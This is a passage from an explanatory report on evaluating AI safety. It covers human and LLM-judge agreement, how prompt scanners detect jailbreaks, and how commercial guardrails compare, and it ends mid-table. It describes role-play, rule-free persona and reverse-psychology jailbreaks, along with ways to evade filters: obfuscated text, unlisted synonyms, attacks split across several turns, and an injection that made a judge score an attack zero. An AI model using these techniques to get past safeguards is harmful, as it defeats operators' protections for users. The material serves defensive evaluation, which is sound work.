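- *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers responses to users with signs of psychosis. Three judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus, but on single criteria the figure ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.
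- *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that its researchers agreed with a judge on 91% of decisions about dangerous answers (κ = 0.82) but on only 79% of decisions about needless refusals (κ = 0.58). They had deliberately picked difficult examples.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst agreement. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, used one judge to screen the responses, and collected human labels for 6,642 that the judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or about 22%. The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful, and on average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

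The title exaggerates how badly judges do on ordinary test material, because people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged. This leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. However, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found weak results on a set of responses without that filter, 21% of which were real jailbreaks. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the jailbreaks and most of what it flags is real. Judges with ordinary instructions scored between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the language model.

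Automated judges tend to err by labelling safe responses as unsafe. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human reviewers relabelled as safe 11.33% of the responses that a judge had labelled unsafe, but disagreed with fewer than 2% of its "safe" labels. Maple and colleagues also found that judges flagged too many safe responses. These errors make models look less safe and attacks look more effective than they are, especially if an attacker generates thousands of responses and a single flag counts as success. If the judge in Scale AI's September 2026 run had the same tendency, the 44% violation rate for the worst model was somewhat too high.

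A provider can also make its judge look better by comparing it with people only on easy items. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people graded 216 records of AI systems using computers and agreed on 210. The judge matched them on 202 of those 210, or 96.19%. The comparison left out the six records that people found hard, where the two graders disagreed.

### Role-play and fiction

No study seems to measure graders' agreement on role-play or fiction separately, although a user's intent is least clear there. The nearest result is in *Paved with True Intents* (2026). Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues took prompts from an existing safety dataset and kept those that a group of classifiers found hardest to label as harmful or safe. The dataset's makers had marked 70.1% of these as adversarial. Six university students read the prompts without seeing the original labels, wrote down what each user wanted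 and rated the harm. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, agreement on harmful versus safe had a kappa of 0.55.

Several of the examples Ferrao and colleagues published are role-play. In one, the user casts the model as a sharpshooter in a ruined future and asks for tips on aiming in a video game. The annotator called this completely safe. Another prompt, which asks how to become the apprentice of a fictional master poisoner, was labelled "uncertain safe". That is reasonable, since the answer could be a harmless scene or real information about making poisons. But they chose their prompts for being difficult, so we can't tell from the 0.55 how much of the disagreement came from the fiction.

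Other evidence is consistent with this but inconclusive. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists hypothetical scenarios among the prompts that graders disagree on most, but those graders were language models. Maple and colleagues excluded one attack based on framing and deception from their results because of a limitation in their automated evaluator. Role-play was among the most successful attacks in the same benchmark, so errors in grading it could change the overall result.

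Graders also often encounter fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) estimates that 34% of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, include a request for fiction.

Written rules can settle some of these cases, but teams settle them differently. Scale AI's graders score the prompt first and ignore the fictional wrapping. Under the rules in *AILuminate* (2025), an earlier MLCommons benchmark, graders judge the response and assume good intentions when the case is truly ambiguous. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response that largely complies but is framed as fiction counts as harmful. Graders within each team could therefore agree perfectly while the teams label the same story differently.

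### Two cases from Singapore

Singapore's assurance programmes have published accounts of how testers divide work between people and software. AI Verify Foundation describes how Advai, a British testing company, examined CheckMate in 2025. CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that people can send suspicious messages to. Its AI system searches the web, checks links and drafts a note on whether the message is a scam or false.

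Advai began with 450 ready-made test prompts. These were a poor measure of CheckMate's robustness because the service accepts a narrow kind of request and reviews its own answers. Advai's experts therefore wrote prompts specifically for CheckMate, and the testers ran 386 of them. Advai then used a language model to generate 380 more in the same style to estimate how often the failures occurred. Software extracted CheckMate's verdicts and checked for toxic or false content. People reviewed the results and also judged how transparent the answers were to users, for instance whether they included a disclaimer.

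A scammer who attacks CheckMate has to fool the person who receives the message as well as the software. A strange spelling might get past the AI system but make readers suspicious, and a human tester is better placed to notice that. Human evaluation took 115 of the 137 hours Advai reported, or about 84%. Building the partly automated tests took another 16 hours, and connecting the systems took 6. Although the account is good evidence of what the reviewers did, it doesn't include a measure of agreement between them, so it doesn't show how accurate they were.

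In a 2026 sandbox case, the testing company AIDX Tech examined a feature of the job site JobStreet that tells candidates how well they fit a vacancy. AIDX used a language model to invent candidate profiles and hid hostile instructions in some of them. An LLM judge then scored how far the system followed those instructions, from 1 to 5. The bias tests alone used about 5,000 profiles, too many for a small team to read closely.

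AIDX's staff instead checked samples of the invented profiles and of the scores, including the judge's reasons. This helped them find faulty prompts before the same error spread through thousands of results. Rerunning the software would probably not have revealed such an error, because a badly worded instruction to a judge skews every score in the same way. The project took AIDX 40 working days, including ten to analyse the results and draft the report, and took JobStreet's owner four. There is no separate figure for the manual checks.

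### When the reviewer is the problem

The Singapore testers had good reasons to involve people, but a person who only reviews the software's answers may add very little. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community discussions by theme. Among workers who saw no suggestions, the majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. Among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%. The suggestions did not save time.

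Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as the correct answers for grading GPT-4. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions also made the workers agree with each other more, so a high kappa can mean only that everyone followed the same suggestions. The workers were sorting themes rather than judging harm, and experts may be harder to sway, but the experiment is still strong evidence against asking a person to "confirm" a judge's score.

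The usual remedy is blind grading. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI systems that operate phones, two experts graded each response without seeing the model's name, the automated score or each other's marks. A third expert settled the uncertain cases. Blinding is harder for reviewers of a prompt scanner's flags, because they see a prompt only when the scanner has flagged it. An operator can mix in prompts that the scanner let through, which would also help keep reviewers from dismissing everything after a long run of false alarms.

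Evidence on fatigue is less direct. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) reports that every writer on a project to produce balanced answers felt distress and a lack of motivation at some point, but these people were writing answers rather than grading them. The students who worked for Ferrao and colleagues labelled about 320 prompts each at a median of 57 seconds per prompt, or roughly five hours of difficult and sometimes unpleasant reading. They could skip any prompt they did not want to label.

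Double marking, in which two people grade each item independently, catches many of a tired grader's slips. For *AnimalFarm*, the two graders disagreed on 4% of images, and a third person settled these, judging about two-thirds of them hateful. A single grader would have got some of those wrong without anyone noticing. However, double marking takes twice as much grading. Maple and colleagues had human labels for 859 responses, but only 40 were graded by all nine reviewers, and the rest had one reviewer each.

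Unclear rules are easier to fix, because graders can practise on a calibration set, a small batch of examples that they label and discuss before the real work. The three experts for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) each labelled 50 examples and discussed their differences until they agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa on a set of disputed items was 0.74. A calibration set can also be used to screen graders. Outside labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 labels they checked.

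Practice can't remove a disagreement about values. The psychiatrists still disagreed after a 90-minute calibration session. The annotators of *DisaBench* tended to give the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. *PluriHarms* (2026) likewise found that judgements of harm depended on how the rater's background and psychology interacted with the prompt's content.

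An expert panel is useful here mainly if its members differ and the report shows how. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging psychiatrists' scores because the average may not match any psychiatrist's idea of good care. A company planning a counselling service would learn more from knowing that one of three psychiatrists considered a response unsafe, and why, than from an average score of 3.7.

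## How a prompt scanner reads a request

Human graders can spend several minutes on a difficult prompt and still disagree about it. A prompt scanner has to score every prompt a service receives, usually within a few seconds, and people review only a small share of the results.

Scanners use four main methods. They search the prompt for written patterns, compare it with a store of known attacks, run a small classifier trained on labelled examples, or have an LLM judge apply a written policy. Among open-source tools, LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner uses a classifier, Vigil combines pattern search and a store of known attacks with a classifier, and Rebuff combines the same two methods with an LLM judge. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested each method in these tools separately. The study is a good guide to how the tools compute their scores, but all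 its attacks tried to make an application reveal its hidden instructions, so it has no results for role-play.

Two of the tools, Rebuff and Vigil, are more useful as examples than as products. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, lists Rebuff as archived since May 2025. Adam Swanda, Vigil's creator, said in Help Net Security's *Vigil* that he saw the tool more as a demonstration of what was possible than something he expected people to use directly in production.

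Three requests help to compare the methods:

- A novelist asks for a speech in which a burglar boasts to his apprentice. The scene needs a frightening character but no working method.
- A second user has asked how to defeat a particular burglar alarm, and the model has refused. The user asks again, this time telling the model to answer as a character who has no rules.
- A third user wants the same instructions but uses reverse psychology, wording the request as if they wanted the opposite.

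The likely results for these requests follow from how each method works. They are not measurements.

### Written patterns

The simplest scanner searches the prompt for phrases that often appear in attacks. Its rules are usually regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match a set of similar strings, such as "colour" and "color". The result is normally either a match or no match. Rebuff instead scores how closely parts of the prompt match its stored phrases and flags a prompt that scores above 0.75.

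OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, offers a free scanner of this kind. It checks each request against the patterns on its own systems before forwarding it, which adds very little delay. The operator chooses whether OpenRouter records a match and lets the prompt through, replaces the matching words, or rejects the whole request.

Attackers can disguise a phrase so that a model can still interpret it but a simple search misses it. OpenRouter also scans a cleaned-up copy of the text to catch these phrases. It replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, removes spaces between the letters of a word, and decodes text in common computer encodings. It also allows for some misspellings, but only if the corrected phrase would match one of the patterns. Otherwise, an ordinary typo could get a harmless prompt blocked.

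Cleaning up the text doesn't help when an attacker uses different words. Gakh and Bahsi found that Vigil and Rebuff both missed prompts containing one verb because it was on neither tool's list, though a person would have recognised it at once as a synonym. Munirathinam adds that patterns miss attacks in languages other than English.

The novelist's request would probably pass, since it contains no stock attack phrase. It could still cause a false alarm if the burglar told his apprentice to forget his previous orders. OpenRouter warns of a similar problem with legitimate prompts about security testing. The scanner would catch the persona request if the user described the character's freedom from rules in a familiar phrase, but would miss it if the wording were new. The reverse-psychology request would almost certainly pass because its wording is ordinary.

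### Similarity to known attempts

A second kind of scanner looks for prompts with a similar meaning, even if the words differ. It uses an embedding model to turn the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The scanner then compares the new vector with those of known attacks, usually by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

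Here a and b are the two vectors, a · b is their dot product (found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results), and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Rebuff retrieves the 20 nearest stored attacks and uses the highest similarity as its score. Vigil uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a low number is suspicious. In Gakh and Bahsi's test, the default thresholds of both tools produced many false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi instead chose a similarity of about 0.83 for Rebuff and a distance of about 0.17 for Vigil, which are almost exactly the same cut-off.

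Suppose the persona request has a similarity of 0.88 to its nearest stored attack, the novelist's request 0.79 and the reverse-psychology request 0.70. With a threshold of 0.83, the scanner would flag only the persona request. That request would score high because many known attacks also introduce a character without rules. The data that Gakh and Bahsi loaded into both tools included "virtualization" attacks, which set up an imagined situation for the model. The novelist's request could come fairly close to these attacks because it also asks the model to speak as somebody else.

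This method takes more computation than a pattern search because the scanner has to compute a vector for every prompt and search the store. Somebody also has to keep the store current, since the scanner can't detect an attack unlike any in it. In Gakh and Bahsi's test, Rebuff at first caught 72% of simple attacks disguised with odd characters, and nearly all of them after the researchers added prompts with the same kind of disguise to the store.

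Vigil and Rebuff can both add newly detected attacks to their stores automatically. This saves work, but if the scanner wrongly flags the novelist's request and stores it, it becomes more likely to flag the next novelist's request too. Adding reverse-psychology attempts would create a similar problem, because a homeowner who sincerely wants to prevent a burglary might write almost the same sentence as the third user.

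### A small trained classifier

A classifier learns from a large set of prompts that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside a small neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels. Because the classifier doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases, it can often recognise an attack that is worded in a new way.

Such a network typically computes a single number z for each prompt and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

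score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95. The score depends on the training examples, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 out of 100 such prompts in a service's own traffic are attacks.

These classifiers need little computing power because they are small. Munirathinam mentions versions of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), whereas chat models usually have billions.

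LLM Guard and Vigil can use the same classifier, made by the security company Protect AI, and still report different results. Vigil reports the classifier's score. The version of LLM Guard that Gakh and Bahsi tested compared the score with a fixed threshold of 0.92 and returned only 0 or 1, so an operator couldn't tell a borderline prompt from an obvious attack. The sample code in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* has an adjustable threshold, set to 0.5, so an operator should check what the installed version does.

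LLM Guard can score a prompt as a whole or sentence by sentence. Scoring by sentence helps find a single hostile sentence in a long document, but it gives a harmless document more chances to trigger a false alarm. In Gakh and Bahsi's test, it raised the false positive rate from 12.7% to 15.7%.

Microsoft lists role-play as one of four types of user attack for its commercial scanner, Prompt Shields, along with attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations inside a prompt, and encoded text. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested the scanner's models, and warns that quality may vary in others. A separate shield checks documents for prompt injections, such as the hidden line on the restaurant's web page.

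According to the documentation for Microsoft's Foundry platform, Prompt Shields returns two true-or-false values for each prompt, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the prompt. Operators get no score and set no threshold, but they can choose whether the shield blocks attacks or only marks them. If it blocks too many harmless prompts, Microsoft suggests switching to marking, which also lets attacks through.

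Microsoft's definition of role-play has two parts. The first is telling the system to act as another persona without its existing limits, which is exactly what the second user does. The second is attributing human qualities to the system, such as emotions or opinions. Read literally, that could include a lonely user who asks a chatbot how it feels. The novelist's burglar doesn't remove any of the system's limits, but he has emotions and opinions, so it is unclear whether the definition covers him. Microsoft recommends the product for creative-writing services, among others. It says the product can block a prompt likely to produce offensive content and suggest changes, which a crime writer may find a nuisance.

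How a classifier treats the novelist depends largely on its training examples. If nearly all the role-play in those examples came from attackers, it may have learned to treat role-play itself as suspicious. Developers can correct this by adding plenty of harmless fiction. Munirathinam describes a related weakness, in which classifiers wrongly flag many legitimate questions about attacks. The persona request would probably score high because it resembles many of the labelled attacks. The reverse-psychology request would probably score low unless the training set contained similar attempts, in which case the set would also need enough sincere questions for the classifier to learn the difference.

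### An LLM judge with a written policy

An operator can also have an LLM judge check each prompt against a written policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to do this with a model that anyone can download. The policy goes in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the text to check goes in the user message. The operator can change the rules by rewriting the policy, without training a new classifier. The UK government's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026) describes its guardrails as an extra language model call that checks text against rules, for example to decide whether a user is attempting a jailbreak.

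OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* is a ready-made judge for developers. It returns a verdict, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and, optionally, a short reason. Its default model is GPT-4.1 mini, and the recommended starting threshold is 0.7. Its Python documentation lists role-play and fictional framing among the tactics it looks for when a user employs them to justify restricted content. This condition helps a novelist because the judge is supposed to consider the purpose of the fiction as well as its presence.

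The judge checks only for manipulation. OpenAI's policy tells it not to flag a plainly harmful request, which a separate moderation filter is supposed to catch. If the second user dropped the persona and asked again about the alarm, the judge would be less likely to flag the prompt, even though the user wanted the same thing. An operator who installed only the jailbreak detector would have to rely on the chat model to refuse such requests.

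A language model costs more and takes longer than the other methods. OpenAI measured a median time per check of about 1.5 seconds for GPT-4.1 mini and about 7.4 seconds for GPT-5. Leaving out the written reason for each decision cut the median time by 40% on average. OpenAI recommends leaving the reasons out in live use and turning them on for development, but a human reviewer of flagged prompts would then lose some useful information.

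The confidence score is also less exact than it looks, because the judge writes the number as part of its answer. When Gakh and Bahsi used GPT-3.5 as the judge in Rebuff, some attacks made it repeat its instructions or reply with a phrase the attacker had asked for. Rebuff then produced an error because the reply was not a number.

The judge is itself vulnerable to prompt injection because it has to read the attacker's text. Gakh and Bahsi took an attack and added text meant only for Rebuff's judge, which then gave the attack a score of zero. GPT-4o, a more capable model, made the same mistake. The fault was in how Rebuff inserted the user's prompt among the judge's instructions, so the researchers recommend cleaning the prompt before inserting it.

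An LLM judge is most likely to classify all three requests correctly. It can identify that the novelist wants a speech and that the persona disguises a request for instructions. The third request is still difficult, as it is for human graders, because reverse psychology changes the request itself, while a persona usually leaves the harmful request visible in the prompt.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI names reverse psychology as a category, though OpenAI's list includes indirect phrasing and emotional manipulation, which might cover some cases. If a user asking about burglar alarms taunts the model for being too cautious, the taunt is a clue because it has little to do with alarms. There is no such clue if the user merely asks for the opposite of what they want.

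### Setting thresholds and combining results

The threshold an operator chooses determines whether the scanner more often misses attacks or flags harmless prompts. Gakh and Bahsi found that Vigil's classifier caught 98.6% of attacks and flagged 5.0% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.98. At 0.999, it caught 96.8% of attacks and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. The higher threshold requires much stronger evidence, even though the two numbers are close, because they correspond to z values of about 3.9 and 6.9.

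A threshold that suits one scanner may be wrong for another. With Rebuff's judge instructions and the threshold of 0.9 that comes with them, GPT-4o flagged 64% of attacks and no harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to about 0.75 raised those figures to 87% and 2.1%. Gakh and Bahsi chose their best thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the results, so results on a new service would probably be somewhat worse. OpenAI suggests raising its judge's threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 if it flags too many harmless but edgy prompts, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. It adds that smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier.

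An operator who uses several scanners also needs a rule for combining their results. Rebuff's developers recommend raising an alarm if any one method flags the prompt, while Vigil by default requires at least three. Suppose three scanners each catch 90% of attacks, wrongly flag 2% of harmless prompts and make their mistakes independently. Under Rebuff's rule, they would catch 99.9% of attacks but flag almost 6% of harmless prompts. If all three had to agree, they would flag almost no harmless prompts but catch only 73% of attacks.

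Real scanners don't make mistakes independently. A reverse-psychology request with no suspicious words could pass all three, and then neither rule would help. Gakh and Bahsi also criticise Vigil for requiring its classifier and its store to agree. The classifier can recognise some new attacks, but the store doesn't contain them, so requiring agreement can suppress a correct alarm.

Lowering the threshold far enough would catch the third user, but it would also flag the sincere homeowner's question if that has nearly the same score. Adjusting the threshold can't separate two requests that the scanner scores alike, so the operator needs more information about the users or a method that distinguishes the requests.

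### What a scanner could detect in role-play

Besides detecting role-play in a prompt, a scanner could check whether the prompt frees the character from the model's rules. A burglar in a novel can break the law without the model having to change how it treats requests. The scanner could also compare how much detail the user asks for with how much the scene needs. Few thriller readers need the alarm's model number and a tested sequence of steps to feel the danger of a break-in.

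A scanner could also ignore the story and score the request inside it, much as Scale AI's graders do. This works only if the request remains recognisable. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that it does. The study examined what happened inside four open-weight models when role-play led them to answer requests they would otherwise have refused.

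The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both public test sets. For each, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. A made-up example is a request for a plan to burgle a house, paired with one for a plan to secure it. They gave the models each request twice, once on its own and once inside the same role-play text. Within each condition, the paired prompts differed only in the request, so differences inside the model were less likely to come from the topic or the story.

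The models refused harmful requests much less often when the requests came inside role-play. They refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set. With role-play, the average refusal rate for the same requests was between 0% and 10.4%.

To see what had changed, the researchers used the vectors with which a language model represents each token as it processes a prompt. They averaged these vectors over the tokens of each request and then over many requests, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a vector that represents the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Call it r for the plain prompts and d for the role-play prompts. The projection score measures how much of the original difference remains:

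score = (d · r) / (r · r)

If r is (2, 0) and d is (1.6, 0.5), the score is 3.2 / 4, or 0.8. The model has kept 80% of the difference in its original direction. If d shrinks to (0.2, 0.4), the score is only 0.1. The real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score in two places: at the request itself, and at the tokens that mark the start of the answer, just before the model writes its first word. These are the results for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

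| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the start of the answer, refusal lost | At the start of the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | 0.067 | none |

"Refusal lost" means the model refused the plain request but not the role-play version, and "refusal kept" means it refused both. Qwen3 has no figure in the last column because it never refused under role-play.

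The difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore stayed strong at the request but was much weaker at the start of the answer, though it was stronger there when the model still refused. Results on HarmBench were similar, with scores of 0.79 to 0.88 at the request and 0.09 to 0.25 at the start of the answer when the model stopped refusing.

Part of the contrast between the two places arises because these models process text from left to right. Role-play instructions that come after a request can change the start of the answer but not how the model represents the request itself, so a high score at the request is less surprising than it may seem. The comparison between lost and kept refusals avoids this problem because both scores come from the same place in the prompt.

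That comparison has its own weakness, since the models kept refusing so few requests that some groups had fewer than ten. The researchers repeated the analysis using only groups of at least 20, and the gap remained for all three models that had both kinds of result. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the message probably doesn't explain the whole result.

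To test whether the weaker signal affected refusals, the researchers added back the missing difference at the start of the answer. With the best settings, some models then refused every role-play request they had previously answered. This is good evidence that the signal influences refusal, although the researchers chose the settings and measured their effect on the same requests. In a related experiment, edits that made the models more cautious also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A model repaired this way might therefore refuse the novelist too.

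Chowdhury and colleagues did not test a prompt scanner. Their score compares averages over many pairs, so it can't be used to tell whether a single prompt is an attack. An ordinary scanner reads only the text and has no access to these vectors, unlike a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal states. The study also used four fairly small models and only English requests. Still, it makes it more plausible that a separate judge could recognise a harmful request inside a story, even when the chat model answers it. It gives less reason to expect this with reverse psychology, where the harmful request may not be in the text.

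### Attempts spread over several turns

Like a human grader, a scanner can miss an attack spread over several messages if it judges each one separately. Suppose a user asks four questions about alarms, each of which could come from a curious homeowner. A scanner that reads them one at a time scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, all below a threshold of 0.7. Read together, they might add up to a plan for breaking into one particular building and deserve a score of 0.85. No formula that combines the four separate scores can reliably detect this, because four unrelated questions could receive the same scores.

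A scanner without the conversation history also can't judge a message such as "Can you make the second part more detailed?", because it can't tell whether the second part is from a cake recipe or something harmful.

Conversation history is especially useful for the second and third users. The best evidence against the persona may be that the model refused the same request two messages earlier. If a user asks how to defeat an alarm, gets a refusal and then asks for the opposite, a reviewer has good reason to doubt that the new request is sincere. The switch doesn't prove bad intent, though, since some people rephrase a question after realising how it sounded.

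OpenAI's judge reads up to the last ten turns by default, and developers can change this number. If they set it to one, the judge reads only the latest message. Longer histories cost more because the judge processes more text each time. They can also make fiction harder to judge. After thirty pages of a crime novel, a conversation contains many threats and much violence, and a judge might mistake the progress of the plot for a gradual attack.

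OpenRouter's pattern scanner checks every message in a request by default, including earlier turns, so it can find a suspicious phrase in an old message. But it applies the patterns to each message separately, so it can't detect when several innocent messages together form a harmful request.

An attacker can also start a new conversation, which leaves the scanner without the earlier messages. Munirathinam's own scanner, prompt-shield, deals with one version of this problem by keeping a record for each source of prompts. If a source repeatedly sends prompts that score just below the threshold, the scanner becomes stricter with it. In a test, ten such prompts caused the scanner to block a later one whose score would normally have been too low to block. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it stops real attackers, who may use several accounts. The mechanism could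 also be unfair to people who share a source. If a whole school used one account, a few pupils testing the limits could make the scanner stricter with everyone else.

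## How scanners perform on fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a collection of prompts already labelled as attacks or as harmless. Testers run every prompt through a scanner and calculate its detection rate and false positive rate. These tests are easy to repeat, and testers can use the same prompts for every scanner. But the results depend heavily on which prompts the testers chose, and attacks usually make up a much larger share of a test set than of ordinary traffic.

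### Three cloud platforms

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by the Unit 42 research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is one of the more detailed comparisons of commercial products. It covers the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms through which businesses use language models. The team finished testing before 10 March 2025, so the products have probably changed since. It did not name the platforms, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether newer versions do better.

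The team put the same language model behind each platform's filters and turned on every filter for harmful content and prompt attacks at the strictest setting. Of the 1,123 prompts it ran, 1,000 were harmless. These came from four datasets of photography prompts, short factual questions, maths problems and Python code, with some edge cases that used words like "drugs" or "kill" innocently. The other 123 were single-message jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The team started with 300 and kept only those that human evaluators had previously judged successful.

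These are the results for the filters that read the user's prompt:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked, out of 123 | 65 (52.8%) | 112 (91.1%) | 114 (92.7%) |
| Harmless prompts blocked, out of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Jailbreaks missed | 51 | 11 | 9 |
| Role-play prompts among those missed | 42 | 10 | 7 |

Platform 2 did best overall. It blocked two fewer jailbreaks than Platform 3, a difference that could easily be chance, and produced less than a twentieth as many false positives.

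Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code. If the four datasets contributed 250 prompts each, Platform 3 blocked about 38% of the maths prompts, 10% of the code prompts and 2% of the other prompts. Platform 3 would be unusable for a homework service, but a travel agency might tolerate these errors. Platform 2's six false positives and Platform 1's single false positive were all requests to review code.

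Platform 1's figures contain an error. Its 65 blocked and 51 missed jailbreaks add up to 116, not 123, so it may have missed 58. It has the lowest detection rate either way.

In a second experiment, the team turned off the input filters and tested those that read the model's answers. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, leaving 14 answers for the output filters to catch. They did reasonably well, catching nine, 13 and eight of the 14. Elsewhere, the post gives their counts as only two, one and zero, and describes their blocking rates as very low. The smaller counts may cover only jailbreaks that had already passed an input filter.

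The model's refusals also made the input filters' mistakes less serious. Only five of the jailbreaks that Platform 1 missed led to a harmful answer, and none of the jailbreaks missed by the other two platforms did. More of the missed jailbreaks would have led to harmful answers if the model had been more compliant.

Palo Alto Networks had a reason to look for gaps in the platforms' guardrails, because it sells competing products and advertises them in the post. But some of its choices favoured the platforms. It used the strictest settings, which should catch the most attacks but also cause more false alarms. It also used public jailbreaks, which the platforms' developers could have trained their filters on.

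### Role-play among the misses

Role-play made up most of the misses on every platform, and Palo Alto Networks concludes that it was effective at getting past the input filters. But the team did not report how many of the 123 jailbreaks were role-play, so the figures don't show whether it is the hardest kind of jailbreak to detect.

Platform 1 missed 42 role-play prompts and nine others, so the set must have contained between 42 and 114 role-play prompts. Its miss rates depend on where in that range the true number falls (ignoring the seven unexplained prompts):

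| Role-play prompts in the set | Role-play missed | Other jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% (42 of 60) | 14% (9 of 63) |
| 101 | 42% (42 of 101) | 41% (9 of 22) |
| 114 | 37% (42 of 114) | 100% (9 of 9) |

Platform 1 was much worse at detecting role-play than other jailbreaks if 60 of the prompts were role-play, about equally good at detecting both if 101 were, and better at detecting role-play if 114 were.

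Role-play could well make up a high share of the jailbreaks a scanner misses. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted an early collection of jailbreaks and found that 97.44% of them, all but two, used some form of pretending. Even if a scanner were equally good at catching every kind of jailbreak, most of those it missed in such a collection would be role-play. The JailbreakBench prompts were more varied. One was a direct request followed by a string of jumbled technical terms.

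The counts put a limit on how hard role-play can be to detect. Platforms 2 and 3 received the same prompts, at least 42 of which were role-play. Platform 2 missed ten of these, so it caught at least 76%. Platform 3 missed seven, so it caught at least 83%, partly because it blocked a large share of all prompts.

A better way to compare kinds of jailbreak is to apply each one to the same requests. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, did this with 417 harmful requests from five public collections. They ran ten attack methods against seven language models and recorded how often various filters flagged the prompts. These are the detection rates for three of the methods when the model under attack was Llama 3.1 8B:

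| Attack method | OpenAI's moderation filter | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the request in layers of imagined scenes | 73% | 87% | 100% | 54% |
| Uses a second language model to reword the request | 57% | 67% | 99% | 24% |
| Disguises the request as a programming task | 5% | 56% | 100% | 100% |

The imagined scenes were not the hardest kind to detect for any of these filters. OpenAI's filter and LlamaGuard caught them more often than the other two kinds. Even with no filter, the scenes produced a harmful answer from this model only about 5% of the time. But one automated method poorly represents the variety of role-play that people write. The second language model may also have used role-play in some of its rewording.

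Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every method they tested can be detected by at least one filter. But an operator doesn't know beforehand which method an attacker will use, so they would have to run several filters and accept the false positives of all of them.

Role-play could also be effective against chat models without being especially effective against scanners. Maple and colleagues found that it was among the most successful kinds of attack, but they tested whole systems, where the chat model's own refusals also affect the result. In their tests, jailbreaks didn't always work better than plain requests. For sexual content, the systems gave unsafe responses to 20.31% of plain requests but only 17.67% of jailbreaks.

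### From error rates to hours of review

In the Unit 42 test, about one prompt in nine was a jailbreak. Real traffic probably contains far fewer, and this changes what a flag means. The share of flagged prompts that are real attempts is:

share = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of prompts that are jailbreak attempts, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction represents the attempts that the scanner flags, and the bottom adds the harmless prompts that it flags.

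Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which one in 1,000 is an attempt. That makes 1,000 attempts and 999,000 harmless prompts. If the three platforms' filters performed as they did in the test, and a person spent one minute on each flagged prompt, the results would be:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts flagged | 528 | 911 | 927 |
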